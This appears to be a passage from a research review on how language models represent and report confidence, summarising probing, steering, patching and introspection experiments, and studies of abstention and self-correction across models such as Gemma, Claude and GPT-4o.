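Some probes transfer to very different topics, and this does not depend on wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes from a 2023 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers were right 97% of the time on Spanish-English translations, compared with 49% for a classifier that saw only the words. But when trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the probe for Llama 2 13B was right just 7% of the time, so it usually labeled true statements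 false and false ones true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer could also fall to chance when judging a statement required counting through a list of more than two items.

For models' own answers, how well probes transfer seems to depend on both the task and the model. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that probes transferred well between grade-school problems and olympiad mathematics, which draw on similar skills. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probes on a small Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over simple guessing when tested on another set of factual questions, while probes on Gemma and Qwen models lost all of theirs.

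Probes for the model's verdict on its own answer may transfer between tasks better than probes for correctness, as Lu's results suggest, though not in every case. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the first token after an answer to predict whether Gemma 3 27B would endorse it. A probe trained on a task about whether one sentence follows from another predicted the verdicts on trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.934, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on trivia. The trivia probe reached only 0.587 on the sentence task.

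## How an internal signal becomes a stated confidence

A hidden state can contain information that later layers never use, so a probe that tracks the model's own verdict on an answer does not show how the model produces that verdict. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, for example, linear probes could predict Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence from many tokens in its prompt, but changing the hidden state at some of those tokens had no effect on that confidence. Kumaran and colleagues therefore relied mainly on interventions.

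### Computed on request or stored in advance

One study compared two hypotheses about when a model computes the confidence it states. The "just-in-time" hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence only when it has to state it, by looking back at the question and answer. The "cached retrieval" hypothesis is that the model evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result in a nearby hidden state and retrieves it if asked for its confidence.

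The prompt contained a trivia question, the answer Gemma had given earlier, a line break, and instructions to choose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with the word "Confidence" and a colon. The line break is the post-answer token, and the final colon is the reporting token, from which the model generates its rating. The attention mask prevents the post-answer token from attending to the instructions that follow it. Gemma had to give its rating without writing out reasoning. On 7,858 questions it answered 77.4% correctly, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

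The prompt begins by telling the model that it will see a question and an answer it gave before. This line does not ask for a rating, but it might encourage the model to assess the answer. The set-up is therefore close but not identical to an ordinary conversation in which a model has just finished answering.

### Steering, patching, ablation and swaps

For the steering experiment, the researchers took the average hidden state from 25 "Almost certain" trials and subtracted the average from 25 "No chance" trials. Gemma had answered correctly in all 50, so the vector reflects differences in confidence rather than correctness. They then added or subtracted this vector at one token and one layer at a time.

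At the post-answer token, adding the vector raised stated confidence and subtracting the vector lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62. At the reporting token, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the post-answer token, which served as a control throughout. The just-in-time hypothesis predicts no effect at the post-answer token, so the effect there counts against it. The later peak at the reporting token also fits a signal that forms at the post-answer token and then moves to the reporting token.

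Steering shows that the model responds to a direction, but not that the model's own activity along that direction matters. Patching provides a stricter test. The researchers took 200 trials with high confidence and replaced the input vectors of the answer tokens with averages, so that the model could no longer tell what the answer was. Its stated confidence fell to the lowest label. They then restored a single hidden state from the undisturbed run and calculated

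recovery = (patched − disrupted) / (undisturbed − disrupted)

Restoring the post-answer token at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. For example, if confidence had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, restoring the token would raise it to about 0.24. Restoring the control token recovered nothing (−1.4%). Restoring the reporting token in late layers recovered almost everything, as expected, since the model converts that token's final hidden state directly into the rating.

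Recovery at the post-answer token was partial, partly because the researchers repaired only one token at one layer while the disrupted answer continued to affect every other position. The model may also have other ways of arriving at its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues consider cached retrieval the dominant mechanism in the settings they studied, but a recovery of 24% cannot establish that by itself.

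Ablating the post-answer state by replacing it with an average over high- and low-confidence trials partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25. The model therefore normally makes some use of the information in that state. Ablating the reporting token had a similar effect after layer 30, and ablating the control token had no effect.

These results don't rule out that the post-answer token only contains a copy of the answer, which the model evaluates later. To test this, the researchers copied the post-answer state from one trial into another with a different question and answer. If the state held only the answer's content, the swap should disrupt the rating in much the same way whatever the confidence of the source trial. Instead, states from low-confidence trials lowered the ratings of high-confidence trials, and the reverse swap raised the ratings of low-confidence trials.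 The effect peaked at layer 26 and exceeded the disruption from swaps between trials with similar confidence.

The swap is the best evidence that the post-answer token stores something like confidence. But it also transfers everything that tends to accompany confidence, which could include the model's familiarity with the question's topic.

These interventions mostly kept the model in states that occur naturally, although the stronger steering setting changed hidden states more than they typically differ between trials. The same interventions on the control token changed its state by a similar amount without affecting the ratings, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

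### Tracing the route

The researchers then blocked attention between particular tokens to find out how the information travels. The full instructions contain more than a hundred tokens through which the information could pass, so for this experiment they used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
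| Reporting token to control token | about 10% | none in particular |
| Reporting token to question and answer | about 10% | none in particular |
| Reporting token to post-answer token | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Post-answer token to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

The reporting token therefore does not evaluate the answer from scratch. It draws on the post-answer token, which has already drawn on the answer.

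The results were less clear with the full prompt. Blocking the direct connection from the reporting token to the post-answer token had no effect, presumably because the information could pass through the instructions. When no later token could attend to the answer, 70% of ratings changed. Allowing only the post-answer token to attend to it reduced this to 40%, still well above the 10% in the control condition. The model may therefore also evaluate the answer at some of the instruction tokens, after it has read that a rating is required. The experiments are stronger evidence against a fresh evaluation at the reporting token than against any evaluation after the request for a rating.

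### What log-probabilities leave unexplained

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether stated confidence is a stored copy of the answer's log-probability. They used six summaries of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, including their average, their minimum and the value for the first token. Together, the six explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The post-answer hidden state at layer 40 explained another 38%.

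The token just before the answer provides further evidence. Its hidden state determines the first word of the answer, so on a first-order account it should also influence confidence. But steering, patching and ablating it had no effect on the ratings. A probe at that token explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the post-answer token. (The second figure is higher than the 38% above partly because it includes whatever the hidden state shares with log-probabilities. The two analyses also tuned their regressions differently.)

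Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, as a second-order account predicts. However, their log-probabilities measure the probability of only one wording of the answer, and the post-answer state could also reflect that of other wordings. Agreement among sampled answers would have been a useful baseline.

Gemma's stated confidence, though a richer evaluation than the average log-probability, was slightly worse at predicting whether the model's answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

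### Replications

The same team found the main pattern again when Gemma gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and when it answered mathematics problems and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. The pattern also held in Qwen2.5-7B, although steering had weaker effects there. On MMLU, where most of Gemma's ratings were high, the swaps worked mainly in one direction, from low confidence to high.

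In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral, patching and swapping the post-answer state worked, but ablating it did not disrupt the ratings. This was apparently because the model could use another copy of the information about confidence. Probes showed that this information built up over the model's written reasoning, and that the last token of the reasoning contained about as much of it as the post-answer token.

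### Correctness or readiness to commit

If the post-answer token stores an evaluation, the next question is what the evaluation tracks. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran had models answer a question and rate their confidence. In a separate prompt, each model then saw its answer and chose whether to commit to it or have a fictitious user receive "I don't know" instead. The first prompt did not mention this choice. For each type of confidence, Kumaran calculated

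gap = AUROC for predicting the choice − AUROC for predicting correctness

Across eight models, including four reasoning models, and four sets of questions, the gap between how well stated confidence predicted the choice and how well it predicted correctness averaged 0.16. The gap was about the same for reasoning models as for the others. The same gap for log-probabilities was close to zero.

The gap can be positive even if stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose the estimate is rough, with an AUROC of 0.65 for correctness, and the model withholds every answer it rates below 50%. Stated confidence would then predict perfectly which answers the model withholds, with an AUROC of 1, and the gap would be 0.35.

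In models that do not reason first, log-probabilities were the best available measure of correctness, so Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that they could predict. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise. But in the four non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer (median AUROC 0.64), while it predicted correctness at about chance (median AUROC 0.49). In some cases, answers with a lower remainder were more likely to be correct, although the model was more likely to withhold them.

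This result substantially qualifies the first paper. Stated confidence does contain something beyond log-probabilities, and that part is related to what the model does next, but on these questions it added little or no information about whether the answer was right. The test depends on log-probabilities capturing most of the available evidence about correctness. This assumption is weaker for reasoning models, because their log-probabilities for the final answer miss much of their uncertainty.

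Kumaran calls the underlying state "commit-readiness", but it could equally plausibly be the model's fallible opinion of its answer. The same model produces both the rating and the choice by judging the same text, so any mistake that affects both will make them agree with each other more than with the answer key. Lu's finding that probes meant to detect correctness follow the model's self-judgement fits either description. Kumaran accepts that a biased estimate of being right would still count as confidence.

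The hidden states of Gemma 4 31B showed the same imbalance. Kumaran trained probes on states from the first prompt, which did not mention that the model would later have to choose. The table shows the highest AUROC at each position.

| What the probe predicts | Last token of the question | Post-answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Whether the model will commit to it | 0.68 | 0.94 |

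Most of the information about the later choice therefore appeared only after the model had answered. At layer 38, the probe's scores formed two distinct clusters. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of trials, almost the same as the 15.3% of answers the model later withheld. The directions for the choice and for correctness were at right angles.

To test whether the model uses this information, Kumaran took the direction that separates high from low stated confidence at the post-answer token and removed the part it shared with the equivalent direction for log-probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it withhold more answers. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already committed to most answers. The log-probability direction, without the part it shared with the stated-confidence direction, also affected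 whether the model withheld answers, so the model seems to use both signals.

Kumaran applied this steering at the end of the second prompt, where the model makes its choice. The result shows that the choice responds to a direction found at the post-answer token, but it does not show that the model normally retrieves the state it stored there. The result also comes from a single model. In Gemma 3 27B, the two directions were too similar to separate (cosine similarity of about 0.80).

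Training can make a model's confidence track its accuracy, but the effect may not carry over to other domains. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions similar to the training data. In other domains, it tracked how concentrated their answers were on one option, so a model could be confident in an error that it makes every time.

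### What answer logits represent

If stated confidence depends partly on something other than the evidence for the answer, the logits might be a better guide to that evidence. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) did not study stated confidence, but it tested whether the logit margin between two possible answers behaves like the evidence in a standard model of decision-making.

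In that model, an observer receives evidence

d = Δ + ε

where Δ is the true strength of the stimulus and ε is random noise. The sign of d determines the choice, and its size determines how likely the choice is to be right. Language models have no such noise when they process the same image twice. The researchers therefore made many images with the same stimulus strength but different irrelevant details, such as the positions of objects.

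The decision model makes four predictions. As the stimulus favours one answer more strongly, the model should choose that answer more often, and the logit margin should shift towards it. Among equally difficult images, answers with larger margins should be right more often. And as the stimulus gets stronger, margins should grow for correct answers but shrink for errors.

The last prediction follows from the formula. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then as Δ rises from 0.5 to 2, the average size of d rises from about 1.0 to 2.1 on correct choices and falls from about 0.64 to 0.37 on errors. It falls on errors because noise rarely outweighs a strong stimulus, and when it does, the margin is usually small. A score can correlate with accuracy without showing this pattern.

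Kumaran and colleagues tested three vision-capable models without reasoning and one reasoning model, Gemini 3 Flash, on judgements of contrast, size and shape. The logit margins passed nearly all the tests. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, for example, the margin on the contrast task grew with stimulus strength for correct answers (slope 8.08) and shrank for errors (slope −1.11). The only clear exception was Gemma 3 12B, whose margin for errors on the same task stayed flat.

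The pattern also appeared when Qwen was asked which of two cities has more people, a question that depends on memory. It was right only 61.8% of the time, and the actual difference in population poorly predicted its choices. Its margins still predicted which answers were right among pairs with similar population differences.

In a further contrast test, a model was told to withhold its answer unless the answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. Accuracy was 92.2% on all answers and 99.95% on those it kept. The withheld answers were almost exactly the ones with the smallest margins. But the model withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 91.2% of those were correct. It therefore ranked its answers well but used a far stricter cut-off than the 60% it was given.

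The results were weaker for questions about counting and finding objects in blurred images. Margins still predicted correctness better than the amount of blur alone, but margins on wrong answers did not shrink as the images became clearer. This may not be a failure of the logits, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so the decision model makes no definite prediction for these questions. Even in the simpler tasks, the tests cannot show whether the margin represents the probability of being right or just the strength of the evidence. To find out, researchers would need to vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength.

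The study weakens one assumption behind the first paper, which contrasts stated confidence with "a simple fluency readout" from token probabilities. The logits carry an orderly measure of the evidence, at least in choices between two options. Whether this holds for longer, open-ended answers is unknown. The three papers suggest that a model has one signal tied to how it selects an answer and another that forms after the answer, and that the second has more influence on its stated confidence.

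### Is this introspection?

A model's stated confidence may be only a judgement about the answer, rather than a report about the model itself. Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the model must have privileged access, meaning that its report depends on internal states that an observer could not work out from the input. Second, it must represent its own representations, for example by having one that means "I guessed that answer". They compare this to the way some computer programs can obtain a description of the values they hold in memory and act on it, while others only use the values.

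In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues add the condition that a process counts as introspection only if it provides information about internal states more reliably than any process requiring the same or less computation that is available to a third party.

The stored-confidence experiments do not show that Gemma meets these conditions. The question and answer are in the prompt, and the experiments did not test whether another model reading them could predict Gemma's ratings. The post-answer token may also store a judgement about the world, such as that Sydney is not the capital of Australia. Some philosophers hold that people answer "Do I believe this?" simply by considering whether it is true. On that view, stored confidence might be a kind of self-knowledge that does not require the model to inspect its hidden states. Kumaran and colleagues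 leave the question open.

An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to testing whether a model consults its earlier states when it judges its own output. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind, but forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, Claude usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey added a vector for the forced word to Claude's hidden states while it read the sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often and made up reasons for choosing it.

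Adding a vector for another word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the "bread" vector after the forced reply. Claude's verdict therefore depended partly on hidden states from before the reply, as well as on the visible text. But those states need not represent an intention. The vector may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" seemed a natural reply when Claude looked back at it.

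The question here was whether Claude had meant its reply, not whether the reply was correct, and these two judgments may depend on different internal states. In Gemma, changing the hidden state just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. Lindsey also notes that a model can judge its own knowledge without introspection, as Claude seems to do when it declines a question because it doesn't recognise a name.

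Most of the debate concerns a different experiment by Lindsey, in which Claude had to detect a concept that researchers had added to its hidden states. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it reported no concept in any of the 100 trials where none had been added. Singh and colleagues object that this design can't distinguish detecting tampering from detecting an unusual state, because both are present in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish it from the effect of the prompt.

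In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) likewise found that large open models could detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it. The models tended to name common, concrete things instead of the concept the researchers had added.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, make the strongest case for introspection. They found that detection works with many different prompts, arises in post-training and relies on computation spread over several directions in the hidden states. Detection improved by about 50% when they removed the directions that lead the model to refuse, so models may detect more than they normally report. However, they also describe the mechanism as anomaly detection, which Singh and colleagues propose as the alternative to introspection. Such a mechanism could still help a model judge answers,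 since the model might detect that something is wrong with an answer without representing why.

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of these experiments and repeated several of them on a wide range of models. He describes the results as "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can examine, so he argues that researchers with that access should have to show that their models are different.

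## When models use the signal to abstain, catch errors and revise

A model doesn't need to introspect to use an internal measure of confidence. It could decline to answer when its confidence is low, reject a wrong answer it has written, or replace that answer with a better one. Low confidence is enough for a model to decline, but to correct an error it must detect that its answer is wrong and find the right one.

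### Abstention and the 77% threshold

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ran a four-phase experiment on abstention. They turned 1,000 hard factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first phase, the model had to pick an option, and the researchers recorded the temperature-scaled probability of its choice as its confidence. They measured confidence without an option to abstain because adding one changes the probabilities of the other options.

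The second phase added the option to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and advised the model to be cautious, although every question did have a correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

The researchers then fitted a curve that predicts abstention from first-phase confidence. In its simplest form, this is

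p(abstain) = σ(a − b × confidence)

Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence is about 77%, but this implicit threshold depends on what else the regression includes. With confidence as the only predictor, their coefficients are a = 2.75 and b = 4.87, which give a threshold of a/b, or 56%. The change from abstaining to answering is gradual. Near the threshold, a 10-point increase in confidence lowers the chance of abstaining by only about 12 points.

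Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any other predictor. The others were the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, and how easily a Wikipedia search could find relevant text. Still, confidence left most of the variation in GPT-4o's choices unexplained (a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 is a perfect fit).

Three other models also abstained more when their confidence was lower, but they differed greatly in how often they abstained and how much this improved their accuracy.

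| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Questions it declined | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% |

The last column is calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers that the paper reports. For Gemma and Qwen, the paper gives slightly higher accuracies, which do not match those shares. Accuracy rose by 9 points for DeepSeek, which declined four-fifths of the questions, and by 2 points for Gemma, which declined more than a quarter.

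The researchers tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Their conclusion that confidence guides abstention therefore covers only models that abstain fairly often. Llama might have had a very low confidence threshold for answering, or a usable confidence signal that did not affect its choices.

### Steering a model towards an answer

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's hidden states directly to test whether confidence affects abstention, which a correlation alone cannot show. They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, its preferred answer was far more probable than abstaining, and on the other 25 the gap was small. They used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as a steering vector, which they added or subtracted at the last token of the prompt on 500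 new questions.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. (These figures are averages over layers 30 to 40.)

Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% under low-confidence steering to 53.7% under high-confidence steering. As a share of all 500 questions, right answers rose from about 20% to 50%, and wrong answers from about 14% to 43%. The additional answers were therefore right about half the time, not much less often than the answers Gemma gave under low-confidence steering. The signal strongly affected whether Gemma answered, but it poorly distinguished the questions Gemma would get right from those it would get wrong.

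A probe trained on first-phase hidden states at the same token gave a similar result, predicting correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. After the researchers controlled for stated confidence and answer probability, any remaining information about correctness predicted abstention at chance (0.51).

Adding the steering vector could make the model more willing to answer without making it more confident in the answer. The researchers built the vector from prompts that offered the option to abstain, contrasting states in which the model strongly preferred answering with states in which it only slightly preferred answering. They chose these prompts to match the context in which they used the vector. Kumaran's later experiment on Gemma 4 partly addresses this concern about the vector by steering along a direction for stated confidence.

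To find out how steering worked, Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides a total effect among possible pathways. In one pathway, steering moves probability from abstaining to the best answer. In the other, it changes the rule that links confidence to the choice. The effect through a pathway is a product:

effect through a pathway = effect of steering on the mediator × effect of the mediator on abstention

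Each unit of steering changed the log-odds of abstaining by −0.82 in total. The shift in probability accounted for −0.55 of this, or 67.1%, and the change of rule for −0.22, or 26.2%. (A direct effect remained as well, and the parts do not add up exactly because the model of abstention is nonlinear.)

The analysis behind the 67.1% cannot show that steering altered an earlier estimate of whether the answer was right. Under greedy decoding, Gemma abstains exactly when abstaining is the most probable option, so shifting probability from abstaining to answering is almost the same as changing the choice.

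### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to estimate silently its chance of being right and to answer only if this exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. If it did not, the model was to ask for help. For each level of confidence, the researchers calculated the instructed threshold at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, this is

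balance point = shift + scale × confidence

A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. GPT-4o had a shift of −97.6 and a scale of 1.80, so at 80% confidence its balance point was −97.6 + 1.80 × 80, or about 46%. It was therefore equally likely to answer or abstain when the prompt required about 46% confidence, far less than it had. At the same confidence, the balance point was about 54% for Gemma and about 76% for DeepSeek, which came closest to following the rule.

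All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but the original prompt had little effect on Gemma. The researchers therefore tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most reliably at a threshold of 100%. This suggests that a model can have a usable confidence signal and still need the right instructions to act on it.

Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers controlled for the probability of the answer, although it predicted correctness less well than that probability did. This matches Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks a model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is true. The experiment used only single-token answers without reasoning, so it does not show how models decide when to give up on a long problem.

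### Catching an error after writing it

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues studied what a model does after it answers. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, then saw each answer again and judged whether it was correct. In a third prompt, it saw the question, its answer and its verdict, and gave a final answer.

Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught only about a third of its errors. Its accuracy still rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

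Gemma was much better at rejecting errors it had not made. On a subset of 1,929 questions, it endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, 11% of related but clearly wrong answers, and 2% of unrelated ones. Gemma presumably finds its own errors the most plausible. However, the prompt also described GPT-4o's answers as "the candidate's", so the experiment cannot separate plausibility from a bias towards the model's own work.

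The researchers trained probes on the hidden state at the post-answer token. They compared the probes with the best combination of other measures, including the answer's log-probability, stated confidence and, where relevant, the strength of the model's verdict. The table gives AUROCs.

| What is predicted | Answers tested | Other measures | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's verdict | All answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
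| The model's verdict | Wrong answers | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the model changes its answer | Wrong answers | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the new answer is right | Wrong answers that it changed | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts which wrong answers Gemma will judge wrong and which it will judge correct. Every answer in that row is wrong, so the figure does not show that the probe can separate right answers from wrong ones. Across all answers, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and only 0.46 with correctness. This is the confound Lu identified, in which a signal follows the model's assessment of its answer rather than the truth.

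The probe's success shows that the verdict had largely formed before the model reached the request to verify, which comes after the post-answer token.

### Knowing which errors it can fix

The last row of the table covers a more useful ability, predicting which revised answers will be right. Gemma changed 856 of its 1,764 wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Neither stated confidence nor the strength of the verdict indicated which changes would succeed, but the probe did somewhat better than chance, scoring 0.614. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe scored 0.679, compared with 0.575 for the other measures. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma's probe scored 0.862.

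Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the hidden state encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error. A simpler possibility is that it encodes how well the model knows the topic. To test this, they sampled 20 answers to each question and added the share that were correct to the other measures. Adding the probe still raised the AUROC for predicting whether the final answer would be correct from 0.915 to 0.934. Figures this high suggest that the test included answers the model had left unchanged, which are much easier to predict, so the result is weaker evidence about the 856 answers that matter most.

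The study also leaves open how the signal leads to a revision. Gemma changed 97% of the errors it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed, but the third prompt included its written verdict, so it could have simply acted on that text. The errors it had endorsed provide evidence that the signal can affect revision without going through the written verdict. Among them, the probe predicted which answers the model would change with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the other measures.

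### Sufficient but not necessary

The researchers tested whether the post-answer token affects the verdict, using the same patching procedure as in the experiments on stated confidence. They hid the answer from Gemma, which lowered its d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and then restored one hidden state at a time.

Restoring the post-answer token at layer 30 raised d′ from 0.09 to 0.89, recovering 74% of the drop from 1.17. Recovery was complete when the last token of the answer was restored at layer 15 or the last token of the prompt at layer 35. Restoring two tokens just after the post-answer token had no effect at any layer, although probes could predict the verdict from them.

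In the ablation experiments, by contrast, removing the post-answer state had almost no effect on d′ at any layer, whereas removing the last answer token at layer 22 reduced d′ from 1.20 to −0.21. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 after ablating the last answer token alone and 0.31 after ablating both tokens.

The post-answer state is therefore enough to restore most of the model's error detection, but it isn't necessary as long as the last answer token is intact. The two tokens seem to hold much of the same information. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with a recovery of about 70%. By contrast, in the experiments on how Gemma stores its stated confidence, ablating the post-answer token did disrupt the ratings.

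As with stated confidence, patching alone cannot rule out that the restored state is just a copy of the answer. The experiments also changed only the verdict, not the correction that follows. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on reasoning models. Earlier studies had used steering to change how models reflect and backtrack, but had not shown that correctness has a direction that can reliably guide a model to the right solution.

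### When revision pays

A second attempt helps only if the model fixes more answers than it spoils:

gain = (share wrong × share of those revised × success rate) − (share right × share of those revised × share spoiled)

Gemma answered 24.5% of the trivia questions incorrectly, revised 49% of those answers and corrected about 32% of the ones it revised. The first term is therefore 0.245 × 0.49 × 0.32, or about 3.8 percentage points before subtracting losses.

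The actual gain was 3.7 points, so the losses must have been small. The paper's significance test, McNemar's test, allows a better estimate, because its statistic depends only on the numbers of answers fixed and spoiled:

(fixed − spoiled)² / (fixed + spoiled) = 202.3

A gain of 3.7 points on 7,227 questions means that fixed answers outnumbered spoiled ones by about 267. The figures imply about 310 fixed answers and 43 spoiled ones, or a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 0.6. Gemma's strong bias towards endorsing its answers made it miss most of its errors but also protected nearly all of its right answers.

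Self-assessment may not explain the whole gain. The first prompt forbade reasoning, but the final answers often included some, which might have improved them even without self-assessment. Grading could also have contributed, since GPT-4o graded both sets of answers and its grades matched a simple text comparison 93% of the time for the short first answers but 84% for the longer final ones.

The formula also shows that revision gets riskier as models improve, because they have fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose. With Gemma's rates of revision and success, a model that is right 75.5% of the time breaks even if it turns 5.1% of its right answers into wrong ones. A model that is right 95.5% of the time breaks even at only 0.7%.

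### Models that spoiled more than they fixed

When early chat models revised their answers, they often spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review their answer and then answer again, without outside feedback. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. The test had only 200 questions, so the first drop is a net loss of eight answers. It implies that GPT-4 spoiled at least 4% of its right answers, far above the break-even rate.

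GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of review, so it must have abandoned about half of its right answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the request for a review pushed the model towards other options, many of which looked relevant. One round of review also reduced Llama 2 70B's score on the mathematics problems from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on the wording of the request.

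When the researchers used the answer key to stop the model from revising right answers, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. Using the key this way removes the second term of the formula and explains why some earlier studies had reported large benefits. These models could often produce a better answer on another attempt but could not tell when they needed one. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) similarly reported that models could correct an error if someone told them where it was.

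Newer models often do improve their answers on a second pass. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them and reported how many wrong answers each one corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all questions.

| Model and task | Fixed | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
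| Mistral Large, logic formulas | 32.5 | 2.1 | 30.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 17.9 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, open-ended reasoning | 14.1 | 2.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, open-ended reasoning | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 12.75 | 13.25 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, expert multiple-choice questions | 15.5 | 8.5 | 7.0 |

In the logic task, the model has to make a formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. This may be why models changed so few right answers to wrong ones in this task. Across the subtasks of the reasoning benchmark, gains were larger where answers were easier to check (rank correlation 0.65), although other language models rated how easy the answers were to check.

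A net gain in accuracy after revision doesn't always show that a model can detect its errors. On the expert questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was right only 16.5% of the time at first, and it changed about half of those right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose because it had so few right answers to lose.

Stav and colleagues also did not compare a second pass with other uses of the same computation, which can change the conclusion. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate each other, accuracy on grade-school problems reached 83.0% with nine responses, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine independent answers.

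### Checks that run before the answer is ready

A model can fail to notice an error even when it can compute the right answer. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied this in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each model read a short word problem with a worked solution and judged whether the solution was valid. The solution stated a sum and then a conclusion. A faulty one might state "5 + 8 = 13" and then conclude that Jane has 16 apples.

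The four models could usually detect a mismatch between the sum and the conclusion, although Qwen2.5-1.5B did so only about 60% of the time. All four struggled when the same wrong number appeared in both places, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 12.4%. Yet every model could complete the sums with 100% accuracy.

The researchers traced the checks to a few attention heads, small units within the attention component that each detect a particular relationship between tokens. These heads respond when the digits in the two places match. To confirm their role, the researchers took a solution with the same error in both places and replaced the activity of six such heads with their activity on a solution whose numbers differed. The models then became much better at detecting the error, so the models had been checking whether the numbers matched rather than whether the arithmetic was right.

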